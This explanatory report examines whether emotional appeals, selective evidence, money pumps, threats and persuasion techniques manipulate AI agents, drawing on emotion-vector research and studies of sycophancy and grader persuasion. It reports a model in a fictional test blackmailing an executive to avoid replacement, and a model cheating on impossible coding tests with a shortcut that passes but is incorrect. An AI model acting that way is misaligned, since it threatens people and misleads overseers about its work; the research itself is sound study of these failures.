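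Showing an agent only selected evidence is the clearest case of manipulation without emotion. The agent is 97% confident of a claim that the full evidence makes only 50% likely, so the chatbot's influence fits the factual version of the faulty-state definition. The influence was also hidden if the campaign group meant to conceal the selection, and it fits Klenk's definition if the chatbot showed those studies only because they would persuade the agent. The agent's best defences are to ask what other evidence the sender has and to look for studies independently. If it finds the other five studies, its confidence returns to 50%.

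### Preferences that go round in a circle

So far the agent's preferences have been consistent. If they aren't, somebody can take its money without telling it anything false or leaving anything out. The book *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with an academic in 1955 who can be a full professor at $5,000 a year, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. She won't give up one step in rank for $500, so she prefers full to associate and associate to assistant. But she would give up two steps for $1,000, so she prefers assistant to full.

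The dean lets her swap the full professorship for the assistant professorship if she pays him $20. For another $20 she can become an associate professor, and for $20 more she can be a full professor again. She accepts each trade because she prefers the new contract to the one she has. She ends up with her original contract and $60 less. The dean can then repeat the cycle, and a hundred rounds would cost her more than a year's salary.

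A purchasing program without emotions could also have circular preferences. Suppose its designers tell it to choose the laptop with the better screen unless that laptop costs over £40 more, in which case it should choose the cheaper one. Three laptops cost £500, £530 and £560, and the screen improves with each step up in price. The program prefers the £560 laptop to the £530 one and the £530 laptop to the £500 one, but it prefers the £500 laptop to the £560 one. The rule sounds sensible, so its designers might not notice the circle until somebody exploited it.

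An agent with consistent preferences can give each option a single number. Suppose it values the full professorship at 10, the associate one at 7 and the assistant one at 4. Moving from full to assistant loses 6, so the dean would have to pay the agent to accept that trade. Moving from assistant to associate and then back to full gains 3 each time. The gains and losses around any cycle of trades add up to zero, so at least one trade brings no gain, and the agent won't pay to make it.

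An agent with circular preferences may be able to protect itself by thinking ahead. If it knows that the dean will offer exactly three trades, it can work backwards from the last one. If it took the second trade, it would also accept the third and end up as a full professor with less money. It prefers the assistant professorship to that outcome, so it refuses the second trade and the pump stops.

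Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, discuss pumps designed to work on agents that do think ahead. One such scheme, which *Money-Pump Arguments* calls the Upfront Money Pump, changes the order of the offers. The agent again starts with the full professorship, and the dean tells it everything in advance:

1. The agent can pay $20 to keep the full professorship, and the offers end.
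2. If it refuses, it can swap the full professorship for the associate one, and the offers end.
3. If it refuses again, it can swap the full professorship for the assistant one.

The agent foresees that it would accept the third offer, because it prefers an assistant professorship to a full one. So the second offer is in effect a choice between associate and assistant, and it would choose associate. Its choice at the start is therefore between being a full professor with $20 less and being an associate professor, and it pays the $20. It could have kept the full professorship for nothing by refusing all three offers, but it knows it would accept the third.

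Some philosophers reply that a resolute agent would decide in advance to refuse every offer and then stick to the plan. *Money-Pump Arguments* rejects this defence, partly on the assumption that a rational choice depends only on the options still open. By the third offer, the resolute agent has to turn down a trade it would prefer to make. An engineer who can't repair a program's preferences might still want a crude rule that stops the program from paying to get back something it has just given up.

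The dean isn't coercing the agent, since it keeps what it has if it refuses his offers. It is less clear whether he is manipulating it. He hides nothing in the upfront version, and he didn't create the faulty preferences. But on Noggle's wider account, manipulation induces a mistake, and paying for something one already has looks like a mistake. The dean also fits Klenk's definition, because he makes whatever offers the agent will accept. "Exploitation" is probably the best word for what he does. Coherent preferences are the proper defence, but only against this kind of exploitation. They don't correct false beliefs, and a perfectly consistent agent can still be misled by selected evidence.

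### Threats that work without fear

Someone threatens to wreck a shipment worth £1,000 unless the agent pays him £60. The agent thinks there is a 10% chance that he will do it if it refuses, and no chance if it pays. Refusing therefore costs £100 on average and paying costs £60, so the agent pays, even though it isn't afraid of him. At those odds it would pay anything up to £100, and it would pay the £60 as long as it thought the chance was above 6%.

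In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, Ellsberg (1968) calls this kind of influence coercion, whether its users describe it as blackmail or deterrence. The threat takes away the option of keeping both the money and the shipment. If the threat is genuine, this isn't manipulation, because the agent's judgement is intact. If the man doesn't intend to wreck anything, he is also trying to deceive the agent, but the agent may have allowed for that. If nine in ten such threats are bluffs, the agent is right to put the probability that this one is real at 10%, and the nine bluffers each get £60 because the tenth man would carry out his threat.

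Carrying out a threat usually costs the threatener something. If wrecking the shipment would cost the man £20 and gain him nothing after a refusal, the agent can predict that he won't bother, and it has no reason to pay. Ellsberg lists four ways for a threatener to get round this:

- He can bind himself irrevocably.
- He can put up a forfeit. If he will lose a £50 deposit unless he carries out the threat, spending £20 to wreck the shipment becomes the cheaper choice.
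- He can make the victim unsure what it would be rational for him to do.
- He can appear irrational, or actually be so.

Anger can have the same effect. *Credible Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025) analyses a game in which one player can either share some money, keeping $7 and leaving $13 for the other player, or grab $17 and leave him $3. If she grabs, he can accept the $3 or punish her, in which case both get nothing. If he cares only about money, he will accept, so she can safely grab.

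In their model, anger depends on disappointment. If the second player expected $13 and can now get at most $3, he is $10 worse off than he expected. He will punish her if this disappointment makes him willing to give up more than about 18 cents for every dollar she loses (3/17). If he had expected only $3 all along, he wouldn't be disappointed and would accept. A threat sent beforehand can therefore become credible if both players come to expect that it will work, because he then expects $13 and will be angry if he doesn't get it. In their experiment, players who could send threats punished more often, and the threats deterred other players from exploiting them.

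*Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) summarises the economist's view that emotions act as commitment devices because they make people do things that a cool calculation would rule out. The designers of an agent without anger could instead give it a fixed policy of punishing anyone who takes what isn't theirs, or of refusing to pay anyone who threatens it.

### What a policy of refusal costs

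Refusing to give in to threats works because it makes them unprofitable. According to the lecture notes *Credible commitments*, a person who makes a threat loses something if it fails, whereas a person who makes a promise loses something if it succeeds. If the man knows that the agent never pays, he can gain nothing by threatening it, and he may lose £20 if he carries out the threat.

But the agent doesn't always benefit. When somebody threatens it anyway, it loses £100 on average instead of £60. If it would otherwise face ten threats and pay £600, the policy saves money only if it deters more than four of them. The policy deters only people who know about it and believe it. The agent also has to adopt it before the man commits to his threat. If he has already bound himself to wreck the shipment unless he gets his money, refusing costs the agent the full £1,000.

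Extorters with many victims are harder to deter. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* describes an extorter with twenty targets. If one resists, punishing it shows the other nineteen that the threat is real, so the extorter may even hope that somebody resists. If those nineteen then pay £60 each, whether from fear or calculation, he collects £1,140, far more than the £20 it costs him to wreck a shipment. He is therefore almost certain to punish a refusal, and each refusal costs the agent about £1,000. The policy of refusing is then worthwhile only if it deters more than 94% of threats. But if all twenty targets refuse, he could spend £400 on punishments and collect nothing. So the policy is much more useful to a group whose members all keep to it than to a single agent.

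The agent also has to recognise a threat. *Extortion and trade negotiations* compares each outcome with the default, which is what would have happened if the other party had done nothing. A victim who gives in to extortion ends up worse off than the default, and so does an extorter who carries out the threat. If a dealer asks £60 for a part that is worth £100 to the agent, and keeps the part if the agent refuses, he is just trading, because the agent is no worse off than if he had made no offer.

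Otherwise, the two situations are alike. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade, because in both, the parties are settling how much one will pay to avoid an outcome that is worse for both. An agent that refused every demand of the form "pay or else" would therefore turn down some good deals. The default is also often open to dispute. If a supplier has always delivered a firm's orders within a day and now wants £60 a month to continue, he may be charging for a service he used to provide free, or he may be threatening to delay the orders.

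## What emotional language does inside a language model

Unlike the idealised agent, a language model learned from text written by people with emotions, and it can't predict such text well without taking those emotions into account. Suppose two letters to a phone company both contain the sentence "I have been a customer for eleven years." An angry writer will probably follow it with a threat to leave, and a grateful one with thanks to the engineer who came out on a Sunday. Because the sentence is the same in both letters, the model has to infer the writer's mood from earlier lines to predict what comes next.

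Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) explains why a model would develop internal states that represent emotions. Anger has similar effects in many kinds of text, so one general state for anger is more useful than a separate habit for each. When developers later train the model to act as an assistant, they can't specify how it should behave in every situation, so it may fill the gaps with what it learned about people.

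For emotional manipulation to work on a model through such states, three things have to be true:

- emotional text activates the states;
- the states change what the model does;
- an emotional appeal in an ordinary message changes what the model does by activating them.

There is good evidence that emotional text activates states of this kind. Researchers have also changed the behaviour of several models by altering these states directly. But there is very little evidence on whether a plea or a guilt trip changes a model's behaviour by activating them.

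### How Anthropic extracted emotion vectors

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers. Google's open model Gemma 2 27B has 46 layers, each producing 4,608 numbers. An emotion vector is a direction in the space of these numbers that corresponds to an emotion concept.

Anthropic looked for emotion vectors in its own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers listed 171 emotion words, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "proud", and had the model write short stories in which characters experience each emotion. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, gives the details of the method. There were 205,200 stories, or 1,200 per emotion, and the researchers turned them into vectors in three steps:

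1. They fed the stories back through the model and recorded its activity about two-thirds of the way through the layers. They ignored the first 49 tokens of each story, since the emotion might not be clear yet.
2. They averaged the activity for each emotion and subtracted the average for all 171.
3. They removed patterns that also accounted for much of the variation in emotionally neutral dialogues, because those patterns probably had little to do with emotion.

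In a toy model, the activity at each token might be just two numbers. If they average (5, 2) in frightened stories and (1, 2) in all the stories, the fear vector is the difference, (4, 0). A new passage with activity (6, 9) then scores higher for fear than one with (2, 9). Activation steering means adding or subtracting such a vector while the model runs. Adding half the fear vector to (2, 9) gives (4, 9), and the model continues as if the passage had produced that activity.

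Anthropic measured the vectors' activity across a large collection of other documents and found that each was most active on passages clearly linked to its emotion. The researchers also tested a message in which a user reports taking Tylenol (paracetamol) and asks for advice, changing only the size of the dose. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's reply, and the "calm" vector became less active. Since the rest of the message stayed the same, the vectors must have been responding to more than emotional words.

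In another test, the researchers offered the model pairs of activities and recorded which it chose. The 64 activities ranged from being trusted with something important to helping somebody defraud elderly people of their savings. The model tended to choose activities that activated the vectors for pleasant emotions. When the researchers added one of these vectors while the model read an option, it chose that option more often, so the vectors influenced the choice.

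### Steering with desperation and calm

Anthropic also tested whether emotion vectors affect more serious decisions. In one test, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from emails that the company is about to replace it with another AI system, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The "desperate" vector activated when the model read the executive's pleas to a colleague to keep quiet. It activated again when the model wrote about its own situation, and spiked when the model noted that only seven minutes remained and chose blackmail.

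Without steering, an early, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail 22% of the time across a set of similar scenarios. According to *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), adding the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, while the "calm" vector reduced it to zero. The released model rarely blackmails anyone in this test, so the figures are evidence of what the vectors can do, but provide little evidence of how often customers would encounter such behaviour.

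Other vectors had less obvious effects. Adding a moderate amount of the "anger" vector made blackmail more common, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair, losing its leverage. Subtracting the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail. Anthropic suggests that this removed some of the model's hesitation. If so, functional nervousness had been making the model less likely to blackmail the executive, much as guilt or disgust may stop an accountant from hiding her employer's losses.

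A similar pattern appeared in programming tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. One task asked for a function that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The model's correct solution was too slow, so it used a shortcut based on a mathematical property that all the test lists shared. The shortcut passed the tests but did not work for all lists. The "desperate" vector grew more active with each failure and subsided once the shortcut had passed. Adding this vector made cheating more common, and adding the "calm" vector made it less common.

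Steering is a crude way to study ordinary behaviour because it can push a model into a state that no text would produce. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, steering changed the behaviour of models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters, but it also made some Qwen models (from the Chinese company Alibaba) produce Chinese tokens and a Gemma model produce emoji. Disruption alone can't explain Anthropic's results, though, because steering towards desperation and towards calm had opposite effects.

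Researchers can check for disruption by making an equally large change in a random direction. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, did this with two small Qwen models that classified tweets as positive or negative. They removed the part of the models' activity that lay along eight emotion directions, then compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing random parts of about the same size. Removing the emotion directions reduced accuracy by 2.39 percentage points more than the random removals did in the smaller model, and by 1.10 points more in the larger one. On film reviews, the extra losses were only 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

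These losses are small even though the emotion directions contain a lot of relevant information. A simple classifier given only the activity along those directions labeled about 90% of the tweets correctly. The models evidently relied on other information when Khan and colleagues removed this. So a state can be easy to find inside a model without mattering much to what the model does.

### States that follow the text

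Anthropic found that emotion vectors mostly track the emotion most relevant to what the model is writing or about to write, not a lasting mood of the kind the word "desperate" suggests. If Claude writes a story about a grieving widow, the vectors represent her grief, and they may go back to representing the assistant's own reactions when the story ends.

A local state can still have lasting effects, because the model draws on the conversation so far when it produces its next words. If a customer's first message tells a chatbot that its coldness is ruining his week, the chatbot doesn't need to stay in a guilty state for the next twenty messages. The reproach is still in the text and can activate the state again whenever it becomes relevant. A human clerk might feel bad all afternoon, but the reproach no longer affects the chatbot if the customer starts a new conversation and the service has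 no memory of the old one.

The vectors can also influence behaviour without affecting the model's wording. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted "calm" in the programming tasks, the model cheated, and its writing included capital letters and outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." When they added "desperate", cheating increased just as much, but in some cases the model's written reasoning was composed and methodical, so someone who read only the transcript would have had no reason to suspect desperation. Conversely, a tearful apology may be only a learned response.

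For this reason, Anthropic suggests monitoring the vectors themselves for signs of trouble. It also warns against training models to suppress emotional language, because this training might teach them to hide the underlying states without removing those states.

### Replications on open models

Outside researchers can't repeat the steering experiments on Claude because Anthropic doesn't give them access to the model's internal activity. Anthropic also didn't release its code or stories. Hollowell therefore generated 205,200 new stories with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ran them through Gemma 2 27B, a Google model trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant.

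The emotions were arranged similarly in the two models. In both, the 171 vectors differed most in how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion was, which psychologists call valence. Valence accounted for about 27% of the variation in each model, and the emotions' positions on this scale correlated with human ratings at 0.72 in Gemma and 0.81 in Claude. The vectors differed next most in arousal, which separates excited or frightened states from calm or gloomy ones. Arousal correlated with human ratings at 0.67 in Gemma and 0.66 in Claude. But in Gemma it stood out as a separate scale only with all 171 emotions and in the later layers, so Hollowell did not count it as replicated.

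In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) studied two smaller models, the Swiss-built Apertus-8B and Google's Gemma-4-E4B. At the best layers, the correlations for valence were 0.76 and 0.83. The correlations for arousal depended on which model had written the stories. Both models reached more than 0.40 with stories by Gemma, but at most 0.21 with stories by Apertus. There were only nine stories per emotion from each author, so the arousal results may reflect the stories as much as the models.

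The models also represented valence at different layers. In Apertus it appeared abruptly in the second half of the layers, while in Gemma it peaked before the halfway point and then faded. A monitoring tool that works on one model may therefore miss the same emotion in another if it measures the wrong layer.

The Gemma 2 result makes it unlikely that companies create these states by training models to sound friendly, since nobody had trained that model to be an assistant. Anthropic likewise concludes that Claude inherited its emotion vectors from its initial training on text. Later training made the "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" vectors more active and the "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" ones less active.

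Neither Hollowell nor van der Ben and colleagues tried steering, so their work supports the claim that other models have similar emotion vectors, but not that desperation would lead those models to blackmail anyone. The steering experiments on small models show that emotion vectors can change what a model writes, but they don't show that the vectors affect high-stakes decisions.

### Whether the vectors are more than word associations

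Critics doubt that these vectors are anything like emotions, and some suspect that researchers have found only associations between words. According to *Whether, Not Which* (2026), studies of this kind have used texts full of explicit emotion words, so a method that seems to find sadness may only be finding the word "sad". The paper compares this to a depression test that identifies only patients who say "I am depressed".

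Anthropic's stories weren't supposed to name their emotions, and none of the 300 Hollowell read from his own set did. But a story without the word "afraid" can still convey fear through other words, such as "trembling hands". Hollowell found that much of the arrangement of the emotions was already present in Gemma's word embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent each token before the model processes any context. The correlation with human ratings there was 0.48 for valence but only 0.18 for arousal, so the model must have built most of the arousal structure from context.

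Researchers can also mistake a pattern that represents typical scenes of an emotion for one that represents the emotion itself. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes three apparent examples in a Llama model. A pattern that seemed to represent boredom promoted words such as "wait" and "patience", one that seemed to represent excitement promoted "festival" and "camping", and one that seemed to represent confusion promoted "street" and "sidewalk".

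The Tylenol doses are hard to explain by simple word associations. "Afraid" might stand for danger more than for fear, but the model had to work out the danger from a number. Word associations also don't explain why the "desperate" vector increased cheating when the written reasoning stayed calm.

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) make a different objection in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*. They accept that the vectors influence what Claude writes, and they don't think an emotion has to be conscious or have a body. But they argue that emotions both interpret a situation according to what matters to the individual and reorganise how the individual responds. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares a person to act, and it lasts long enough to shape a whole episode. Goldenberg and Gross see some evidence of interpretation in Claude but none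 of this reorganisation. In their view, Anthropic found learned representations of emotion concepts rather than emotions.

They also point out that brain research hasn't found a consistent signature for each human emotion. One person's fear may look different in the brain from another's, or from the same person's fear the week before. They therefore think a single, stable "afraid" vector looks more like the concept of fear than fear itself. This objection is hard to answer with Anthropic's method, because averaging 1,200 stories produces one vector per emotion however much the stories differ.

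Their argument about reorganisation is less convincing where it relies on how language models are built. They say the steps of the computation are fixed, so nothing in it narrows or speeds up. A model does perform the same sequence of operations for every token, but how much it draws on each earlier token depends on its activity at the time. Researchers could test whether adding "afraid" makes a model draw more on threatening words and less on everything else, and how long the effect lasts after the steering stops.

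Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a functional emotion. Claude's "desperate" vector is a fairly good candidate if a functional emotion only has to affect behaviour as an emotion would, since activating it made both blackmail and cheating more likely. But if the state must also persist and reorganise attention, nobody has shown that Claude has one. The definition matters less for protecting a chatbot from manipulation, because a model that learned about desperation from novels can still cheat when that concept is active.

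None of this is evidence that a model feels anything. Anthropic says so explicitly, and *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) adds that such results are easy to over-read as signs of human-like emotional understanding. *how emotions affect llms*, a comment from Stanford's Luo Lab, considers it debatable whether a language model's emotional computations can teach us about a brain's.

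### Emotional prompts and task performance

Users were trying emotional language on chatbots to get better answers long before anyone had looked for emotion vectors in Claude. In 2023 Cheng Li, Jindong Wang and colleagues tested this technique, which they called EmotionPrompt, by adding sentences such as "This is very important to my career" to ordinary instructions for several models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. They reported a relative improvement of 8% on one set of tasks and 115% on a harder set called BIG-Bench.

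The larger figure is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers scored BIG-Bench so that random guessing got about zero, and many of the scores were low. For example, a rise from 2 to 4.3 out of 100 is a 115% improvement. It is also unclear whether emotion caused the improvement, since a sentence about the user's career indicates that the stakes are high, and in human writing, careful answers tend to follow statements like that.

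*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) later found much smaller effects. It tested prompts that opened with the user expressing an emotion, on six kinds of task including mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. Performance mostly stayed about the same, even with more intense wording. Effects varied more in tasks about social situations, where a user's emotions are more likely to be relevant. No single emotion helped consistently, although a system that learned to choose an emotion for each question did better than one that always used the same emotion.

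Accuracy may be the wrong measure if the worry is manipulation. A guilt trip can't do much to a chatbot's answer to a multiplication problem, but it might well affect whether the chatbot grants a refund or approves of a bad plan. Patel and Liang (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, compared prompts that expressed joy, encouragement, anger and insecurity. The positive prompts made answers more accurate and less toxic, but also more sycophantic.

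### Distressed users and rash decisions

The best test of this kind concerns advice. In *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement*, Shin, Han and colleagues (2026) had simulated users ask six commercial models to approve of a rash decision. One user wanted to quit his office job to write full-time. He had about 500 followers, $75 a month from his essays and six months of savings. The others wanted to borrow money to expand a three-month-old online shop, or to emigrate with no concrete plan.

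Each user presented the facts all at once, over several messages, or over the same number of messages with added distress. The distressed writer said, for instance, that he could only breathe when he wrote. Comparing the last two versions separates the effect of emotion from that of a longer conversation. Another model scored how strongly each reply endorsed the plan, from 0 to 100, without information about which version had produced the reply.

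Average endorsement was 12.2 when the facts came all at once, 18.6 when they came over several messages, and 31.5 when the user was distressed. The 12.9-point effect of distress was statistically significant, but it varied a great deal between models:

| Model | Endorsement, neutral user | Endorsement, distressed user |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0 | 47.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3 | 68.1 |
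| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.2 | 27.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.0 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7.1 | 17.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.1 | 6.9 |

Only Claude Opus 4.8 showed no significant change. Shin and colleagues report that it responded to signs of vulnerability with more caution. Each figure in the table is based on just 18 conversations, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but scores from a second model, made by a different company, showed the same pattern.

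The scores may exaggerate how much the advice changed. They combined eight items, each marked from 0 to 4, and one was a supportive tone, so a reply that gave the distressed writer the same advice more kindly would have scored higher. If this item alone went from 0 to 4, the total would rise by 12.5 points. The item probably didn't change that much, but a kinder tone probably accounts for part of the effect.

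The distressed messages also contained relevant information. Someone who is burnt out and says he may not be able to hold on has a stronger reason to leave his job than someone with the same savings who is merely bored. A thoughtful friend might take that into account without being manipulated. But his distress is a weak reason to think he can live on $75 a month, so a model that became more optimistic about his income would be making a mistake.

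### Distressing stories and anxiety scores

Ziv Ben-Zion and colleagues (2025) tried to measure GPT-4's emotional state by giving it the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, a questionnaire on which people rate statements such as "I am tense". Scores on the section about a person's current state range from 20 to 80. GPT-4 averaged about 31 at first, which would count as low anxiety in a person. After reading accounts of traumatic events such as accidents, violence and combat, it averaged about 68. When the researchers followed these accounts with relaxation exercises of the kind therapists use, the average fell to about 44.

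The change is large, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 became anxious, even in the functional sense. The questionnaire came straight after a frightening story, and a model that continues text will tend to give answers that fit the story. An actor who had just read the same story aloud could also answer in character without feeling tense. The researchers couldn't see GPT-4's internal activity and measured only its answers, so we can't tell from the scores whether its unrelated decisions would have changed too.

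Researchers could check this by giving an open model the same stories and seeing whether its "afraid" emotion vector stays active while it fills in the form. They could then subtract that vector and ask the questions again. If the score stayed at 68, the model would probably be matching its answers to the story without relying on that vector. If the score dropped, the researchers could give the model an unrelated task after the story, such as choosing between two investments, to see whether the state affected anything besides the questionnaire.

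### Testing whether an appeal works through emotion vectors

The experiments on users' messages recorded only the models' behaviour, while the steering experiments altered the models' internal activity directly. To connect the two, researchers would have to study users' messages and internal activity in the same experiment.

Suppose a chatbot grants 20% of neutral refund requests and 50% of requests that give the same facts but reproach it for refusing. Researchers would measure the "guilty" vector just before each reply, then resend the reproachful request while holding the vector at the level the neutral request had produced. If the refund rate fell to about 20%, the reproach would be working mainly through something like functional guilt. If it stayed at 50%, the reproach would be working in some other way. Researchers would also make an equally large change in a random direction, as Khan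 and colleagues did, to check whether the intervention was just disrupting the model.

Anthropic's blackmail test comes closest. The "desperate" vector became active in response to text, without any steering, and altering it changed how often the model resorted to blackmail. But the emails contained both emotional language and an imminent threat to replace the model. The threat alone might have activated the vector, since a number was enough to activate "afraid" in the Tylenol test. To separate the two, researchers would need to compare the emails with versions that gave the same facts in unemotional prose. They also altered the vector by a fixed amount, which isn't the same as removing only the activation that the emails had caused.

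The same method might explain why distress had so little effect on Claude Opus 4.8's advice, though only Anthropic can currently use it to check. The user's distress may have activated the model's emotion vectors less than it did those of other models, in which case a different kind of appeal might still influence its advice. Or it may have activated them just as much, but the model had learned to respond to desperate people with caution, which might also protect it against other appeals.

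## Whether persuasion techniques that work on people work on AI systems

Some techniques that persuade people also change what language models say, but appeals to emotion have generally had less effect on models than claims about facts, sources or past agreement. Pity and flattery were among the weakest techniques in experiments that tested several on the same models. Even so, many models give up a correct answer when a user just says it is wrong, or when several other models give the same wrong answer.

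Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) found in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* that social persuasion made models more likely to comply with requests they normally refuse, though the effect was smaller in newer models.

### The same arguments put to people and to models

On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and mark any reply that changes their mind. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts. They asked eight models to play the person who wrote the post and judge whether each reply had changed their view. The models' answers agreed only slightly with whether the replies had changed the real posters' minds (0.08 to 0.18, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

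Replies that relied on emotion alone had persuaded 42% of the people they were addressed to, but persuaded the models only 24% of the time on average. Only about 60 of the 6,032 replies did this, so the human figure could easily be off by ten points. Replies that combined emotion with an appeal to expertise or personal experience persuaded the models 49% of the time, compared with 43% for people. Confident wording was linked to success with people but not with models.

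The role-play makes these results harder to interpret. When Chen and colleagues asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers, all eight became more sceptical. A model playing someone else may be guessing how that person would react rather than being persuaded itself.

*Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) provides some evidence from people who argued with a chatbot directly. Emotional appeals and personal stories each changed the chatbot's response 40% of the time. A personal story also contains information, so these results don't show how much of the effect came from emotion.

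### Persuading a model that marks maths

Developers often use language models to mark written answers, including answers by other models. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, tested whether a persuasive sentence could raise the mark a model gave a wrong answer. They took maths solutions with deliberate errors, added sentences based on one of seven persuasion techniques, and had 14 models mark them from 0 to 5. The added sentences didn't correct the maths, so they should not have raised the mark.

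The table shows the average percentage change in marks across six sets of questions, calculated from Hwang and colleagues' results for four of the models.

| Technique | What the added sentence does | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Qwen 2.5 14B | Qwen 2.5 72B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Says the grader has approved similar reasoning before | +4.9 | +2.4 | +4.0 | +1.7 |
| Reciprocity | Asks the grader to reward the writer's effort | +2.6 | +2.1 | +2.6 | +1.6 |
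| Identity | Says a grader that values logic will agree | +4.6 | +1.5 | +1.1 | −0.1 |
| Authority | Says an expert has checked the solution | +4.6 | +1.4 | +0.9 | −1.0 |
| Flattery | Praises the grader's expertise | +0.5 | +1.1 | +0.9 | −1.1 |
| Majority | Says most people agree with the solution | +0.6 | +1.4 | −0.4 | −4.5 |
| Pity | Mentions the writer's difficult circumstances | −1.2 | +0.8 | −1.7 | −1.8 |

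Hwang and colleagues conclude that every grader was vulnerable, but the average rises they report, from 0.9% for pity to 3.6% for consistency, include only the cases in which the mark went up. When all cases are included, GPT-4o gave lower marks under five of the seven techniques, and pity lowered the marks given by three of the four models. The rises were also small, with the largest figure in the table, 4.9%, equal to about a fifth of a point out of five.

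Combining techniques had a larger effect. When the Qwen 14B grader read appeals to both consistency and identity, its marks rose by 5.8% to 10.6%, depending on the set of questions. Larger models weren't reliably harder to persuade.

The examples in this experiment mix emotional language with other information about the solution, so it doesn't cleanly compare emotional and unemotional techniques. The researchers' example of pity includes an admission that the solution "may have certain limitations", which strongly hints that it is wrong. Reciprocity, which they class as emotional, raised marks in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and question set, but their example of it also includes a claim that the solution uses "proper reasoning and structure". A better test would give the same information with and without the emotional language, and would include a neutral sentence of the same length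 to show how much the marks change just because the solution is longer.

### Models persuading other models

In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models argue for false statements, such as that the writer Eugen Roth worked in Paris, when he worked in Munich. They tried 11 strategies on 1,919 statements, with each model playing both the persuader and the listener. The table shows how often the listener gave the false answer after some of these strategies. The GPT-4o figures combine the published results for four subject areas.

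| Strategy | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Falcon 3 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 44% | 68% | 19% |
| Flattery | 21% | 34% | 66% | 8% |
| Appeal to future feelings | 26% | 43% | 69% | 19% |
| Conformity | 21% | 43% | 71% | 11% |
| Authority | 33% | 42% | 61% | 21% |
| Repetition | 26% | 55% | 73% | 23% |
| Scarcity | 42% | 46% | 69% | 23% |
| Fluency (making the message easy to read) | 41% | 53% | 76% | 30% |

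Flattery did worse than using no strategy on all four models, although the difference on Falcon was small. Framing, which Ju and colleagues also class as emotional, did better than using no strategy on three of the four. Scarcity worked best on Llama, repetition on Qwen, and fluency on Falcon and GPT-4o. For the three smaller models, the best strategy also depended on the subject.

Each model wrote the messages meant to persuade it, so flattery may have failed for reasons that have little to do with the listener. The model may write clumsy flattery, or its compliments may take up space it could have used for false evidence. Repetition and fluency may work by making the false answer easy to copy, without changing anything one would call a belief. In an earlier part of the study, where the models chose their own tactics, persuasion succeeded less often when the researchers reworded the question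 afterwards, which suggests that the change was shallow.

Ju and colleagues also trained the three smaller models on their own successful and unsuccessful messages, to teach them to adapt their tactics to each statement. They report improvement under nearly all strategies, which is true of Llama and Falcon but not of Qwen. Out of 12 conditions (the 11 strategies and no strategy), Llama improved in all 12 and Falcon in 11, while Qwen improved in four and got worse in eight.

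### When a user objects

A user can change a model's answer without a clever technique. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested 11 leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Each model answered a question, read one line from the user, and answered again. The researchers repeated every exchange without the user's line, because a model sometimes changes its answer anyway.

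The narrator of a short story pours water on an open wound to clean it. Claude Sonnet 5 had judged this acceptable all 21 times it was asked, but in one exchange it changed its verdict to "wrong" after the user said, fairly confidently, that it was wrong.

Models differed in which kind of objection was more likely to change their answers. On 240 moral questions, a fairly confident opposing opinion made GPT-5 mini change its answer 38 percentage points more often, while a mild challenge that named no alternative added only 5 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13 and 22 points. Across the models, susceptibility to opposing opinions was almost uncorrelated with susceptibility to challenges, so a developer who tests only one kind of objection could easily choose a model that is susceptible to the other.

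Insults swayed the models less than civil objections did. Both told the model it was wrong without giving an alternative answer, so the comparison is useful for judging emotional pressure. But it covers only hostility, and a guilt-based reproach might work differently.

The moral questions had no agreed right answer, so Huang and Zhang also gave six of the models arithmetic problems. After most civil objections, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed new calculations in 70–91% of its replies, compared with 15% when nobody objected, and the great majority of these calculations led to the correct side. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly gave in. When it showed no new working after a fairly confident opinion, it switched 98% of the time, and it abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones. Simply counting changed answers would not distinguish Claude Sonnet 4.6's corrections from the cases where Claude Haiku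 4.5 gave in.

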